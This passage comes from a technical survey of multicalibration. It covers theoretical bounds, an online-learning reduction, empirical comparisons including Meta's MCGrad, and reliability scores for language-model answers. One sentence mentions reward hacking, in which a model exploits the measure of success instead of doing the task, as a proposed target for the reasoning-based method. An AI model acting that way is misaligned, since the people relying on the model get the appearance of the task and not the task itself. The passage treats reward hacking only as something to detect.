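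| The same, but only where $u$ lies in one of $K$ intervals | Multicalibration | $K\sqrt{\alpha} + 1/K$ |
| The same in all $K$ intervals at once, with a sign for each | Multicalibration | $\sqrt{\alpha} + 1/K$ |

The last two rows differ a lot in how many rounds they can take. For an error of 0.1 with $K = 20$, a program limited to one interval at a time needs $\alpha = 0.00000625$, or up to 160,000 rounds. A program that can use all the intervals at once needs $\alpha = 0.0025$, or up to 400 rounds, but in each round it must find the best of about a million sign patterns. If the program only gets within $\tau$ of the best fit, the limit rises from $1/\alpha$ to $1/(\alpha - \tau)$ rounds.

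The final rounding is necessary. Suppose a predictor gives every borrower 0.5 plus a tiny amount unique to each record. Its squared error is almost the same as if it gave everyone exactly 0.5, but each level set contains a single record. If the record determines repayment, every level set is off by about 0.5. Rounding merges the level sets, and the errors cancel.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon say their method doesn't necessarily need fewer examples than standard boosting, which takes around $\varepsilon^{-4}$. It avoids rounding in every round but requires a more expressive program, which needs more data. The practical gain is that the lender can choose the grid after training.

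### A reduction from online learning

In forecasting one case at a time, a program can search for the violated test while the forecasts are still coming in. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, combine two components. One is a no-regret learner, which chooses something in every round and, over many rounds, scores nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice. Here it chooses tests. The other component turns the chosen test into a forecast. Each round $t$ has three steps:

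1. The learner chooses a test $h_t(x, p)$, which may depend on the prediction as well as the record.
2. The forecaster sees the record $x_t$ and draws a prediction $p$ at random, in such a way that $\mathbb{E}[h_t(x_t, p)(y - p)] \le \varepsilon_t$ whatever the outcome $y$ turns out to be.
3. The outcome $y_t$ arrives, and each test $h$ scores $\mathbb{E}[h(x_t, p)(y_t - p)]$.

The second step is always possible. For yes-or-no outcomes, we can randomize between two neighbouring grid values, as in the algorithm for linear scores in the previous section. Step 2 also keeps the total score of the chosen tests at or below $\sum_t \varepsilon_t$. The regret is the amount by which the best fixed test outscores them, so

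$$\text{total error on any test} \le \text{regret} + \sum_t \varepsilon_t.$$

This completes the proof, which works for any class of tests that has a no-regret learner. For $n$ tests, a standard learner called Hedge has regret of order $\sqrt{T \log n}$ after $T$ rounds. With a million rounds and the 63 million conjunctions, the average error is about 0.004, ignoring constants. This $\sqrt{T}$ rate doesn't contradict the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for online multicalibration, because that bound applies to the sum form, where the number of sign patterns grows as the grid gets finer.

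Hedge keeps a weight for every test, so it still has to go through the whole class in each round. When the tests are polynomials in the record and the prediction, with bounded degree and size, gradient descent can replace Hedge without listing the tests. For halfspaces on arbitrary data, an efficient no-regret learner would yield an efficient agnostic learner, so the hardness results rule out such a no-regret learner if their assumptions hold.

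Because the learner is interchangeable, Farina and Perdomo can also handle outcomes that arrive late, as they do for a mortgage lender, by using a learner designed for delayed feedback. They also prove a converse for the second step, showing that any efficient forecaster that is multicalibrated for a class can be used to solve the step-2 problem for the tests in that class.

### When ordinary training did as well

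In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns and colleagues tested this kind of search on four datasets, using fast heuristics in place of the ideal learner in their theory. The procedure generally converged quickly and made error rates much more equal across subgroups, with a mild loss of accuracy. Classifiers that met the fairness constraint only for single attributes were still substantially unfair to some subgroups. In *Multiaccuracy* (2019), Kim, Ghorbani and Zou applied multiaccuracy to face classification, correcting a finished classifier without access to its internals.

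Neither study settles whether a separate correction step works better than training a good model on all the data. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) compares the two using more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups such as "Black women" or "married, over 60". It also includes isotonic regression, a standard calibration method that ignores groups and replaces each prediction with a nondecreasing function of it.

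The smallest of their datasets, MEPS, comes from a US survey of medical expenditure and has about 11,000 people. These are the calibration errors in the worst group, after smoothing over neighbouring predicted values:

| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm (2018) | Game-based algorithm (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
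| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

Neither multicalibration algorithm gives a statistically significant improvement for the first three models, which are already fairly well calibrated. The other three benefit, though for naive Bayes isotonic regression achieves most of the improvement. The original algorithm's result is 0.104 whichever model it starts from, and its accuracy is always 83.5 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for the uncorrected neural network. The most likely explanation, though a very tentative one, is that the selected settings used all the training data for the correction and left none for the model.

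 The settings Hansen and colleagues tried did include that extreme.

Reserving training data for the correction generally reduces accuracy. On HMDA, a dataset of US mortgage applications, correction lowered the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. For the neural network, the worst-group error was lowest with 40 percent of the training data reserved for the correction, while accuracy was highest with 10 percent. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower with 40 percent reserved than with 10 percent.

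Correction helped more on images and text, where there was more data. The original algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six cases, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for an image model on tissue slides. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032.

In theory, ordinary training can be enough. If a model already minimizes its loss over a rich class, then shifting its predictions for one group at one predicted value can't lower the loss further, so no such group is violated. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that the known theorem for neural networks doesn't identify which groups a given network covers. Hansen and colleagues' experiments don't answer that either, since they checked at most 20 groups per dataset, all of them easy to name. But the experiments are good evidence that a lender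 with a short list of groups should try ordinary training and isotonic regression first.

### Boosted trees at Meta

Meta has deployed MCGrad, a method that doesn't require a list of groups. Engineers specify which features to protect, and MCGrad uses boosted decision trees, which are sums of many small trees, to find the groups. It fits the trees to reduce logistic loss, with the prediction as an extra feature. After each round, it checks the loss on separate validation data and stops when the loss no longer falls.

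*MCGrad* compares the system with three alternatives on 11 public datasets of 11,000 to 3.2 million people, always starting from a logistic regression. To measure a group's error, it takes the largest total gap between outcomes and predictions over any range of predicted values, and divides by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. The multicalibration error is the largest such ratio over all groups. The average reductions were:

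| Method | Large generated collection of groups | Fewer than 15 named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Tree ensemble without a grid (2025) | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original algorithm (2018) | 1.4% | 36% |

The second and fourth methods received the named groups as input, while MCGrad received only the features that define them. MCGrad's large advantage is on unnamed groups. It was also faster, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups, compared with 1,292 for the tree ensemble and 5,019 for the original algorithm.

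These results look more favourable to multicalibration than those of Hansen and colleagues, and *MCGrad* presents them as contradicting that work. I think much of the difference comes from the setup.

 

Several of the MCGrad study's datasets are far larger than the earlier study's, its starting model is always simple, and most of the gain is on groups that the earlier study didn't check. On MEPS, which both studies used, MCGrad lowered the error by only 2.8 percent.

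In production, MCGrad ran on hundreds of models and made over a million predictions per second. On one platform, engineers compared it in live tests with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to a model's scores. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of 27 models, and Meta switched those models to MCGrad. On a second platform, it improved logistic loss for 88.7 percent of 120 models and expected calibration error for 86 percent. In a later period covering 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26 percent for the worst tenth. Engineers inspected a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in the setup of the training and test data.

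The production figures measure accuracy and overall calibration, not calibration within groups. They show that the correction is safe and useful for most models at that scale, but the evidence that it protects groups comes from the public datasets.

### Reliability scores for language models

A company that runs a language model may want to estimate the probability that each answer is correct. Here the individual $x$ is a question together with the model's answer, and the groups can be topics such as medicine or law. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) adds groups based on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Another language model labels each chain of thought by features such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim.

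Their example from computer security shows why topics alone are not enough. These are answers that a score already multicalibrated over topics rated 70 to 80 percent likely to be correct:

| Chain of thought | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The two errors nearly cancel within the topic. Fedorova and colleagues tested their method on answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to four sets of factual questions. Adding the reasoning groups lowered squared error by 4.5 to 15 percent compared with topics alone, while calibration on the topics stayed about the same. Squared error also fell in a test on detecting unsafe responses. The chain of thought doesn't have to show accurately how the model reached its answer, as long as its features correlate with the score's errors.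 Fedorova and colleagues propose the same method for reward hacking, where a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task, but their experiments cover only hallucinations and unsafe responses.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such regions without specifying groups in advance. They train a neural network to assign each input a position, and estimate the error at a position by averaging $y - p(x)$ over nearby inputs. Training makes the squares of these local averages as large as possible, which keeps overconfident and underconfident inputs apart. They penalise neighbourhoods that are too small, because otherwise the network would give every input its own neighbourhood and reproduce the noise.

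One simulation used 10,000 points in three clusters. The predictions were overconfident in one cluster, underconfident in another and correct in the third, but looked almost perfectly calibrated overall. The estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, some combinations showed distinct regions of over- and underconfidence, and others a fairly uniform bias. Correcting each region separately helped most when the regions were distinct, where isotonic regression was less effective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that local averaging reduces noise once the positions are fixed, but not that training finds the right positions.

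### Measuring the error that remains

Worst-group error is hard to measure because sampling noise often determines which group looks worst. Suppose a predictor gives the true probability, 1/2, to everyone in 20 separate groups of 100 people. The share with the outcome in each group typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.05, and the largest of the 20 differences averages about 0.11, which is more than most entries for well-calibrated models in the MEPS table. With 2,000 people per group, the largest difference would average about 0.024.

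Dividing by the standard deviation, as MCGrad does, avoids this problem but answers a different question. Consider two groups with predictions near 1/2:

| Group size | Gap | Standard deviation from chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6 |

The first group has the larger gap, but it could easily be chance, since even a perfectly calibrated predictor has an average ratio of about 1.6. The second group's gap is smaller and almost certainly real. The ratio also grows with the amount of data, so the same gap of 0.03 would give a ratio of 60 with a million people. A study should therefore report both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it.

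The choice between two common measures of calibration error can change the conclusion. For decision trees on MEPS, Hansen and colleagues found that the game-based algorithm lowered the worst-group error from 0.261 to 0.156 when they sorted predictions into ten bins, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 when they used smoothing instead. The two measures differed less for larger groups, and on datasets of more than 100,000 examples the choice almost never affected which model looked best.

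Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, cover many of these measures by replacing the signs in the sum form with a general weight $w(p(x))$. The error is the largest absolute value of $\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,w(p(x))\,(y - p(x))]$ over all groups $c$ and permitted weights $w$. Weights that change gradually give a smooth measure, and weights that mark a single interval of predictions give a binned one.

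They also show how to estimate the error without a complete set of outcomes. Suppose a lender has a sample of borrowers known to have repaid and a sample of all borrowers with no outcomes, and knows that a share $\pi$ of all borrowers repay. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,w\,(y - p)] = \pi\,\mathbb{E}[c\,w \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[c\,w\,p].$$

If 60 percent of borrowers repay and the self-employed make up 15 percent of those who do, then self-employed borrowers who repaid are 9 percent of the population. If the predictions imply 12 percent, they are too high for this group, with a size-weighted error of 0.03. The method depends on knowing $\pi$, the share of borrowers who repay. If that share were actually 80 percent, the error would be zero.

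No measure can detect a violation that the search misses. MCGrad may return the original predictor without making any corrections, which means only that its trees did not lower the loss on the validation data. By default, each tree has at most five leaves, so it uses at most four features. Starting from a constant prediction of 1/2, MCGrad would therefore miss a parity of five or more attributes like those in the earlier examples, however much data it had.

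The *MCGrad* comparison computed errors over a fixed collection of groups, so they don't depend on what the trees found. Each figure estimates the worst error within that collection, and the worst error in any larger class containing the collection is at least as high.
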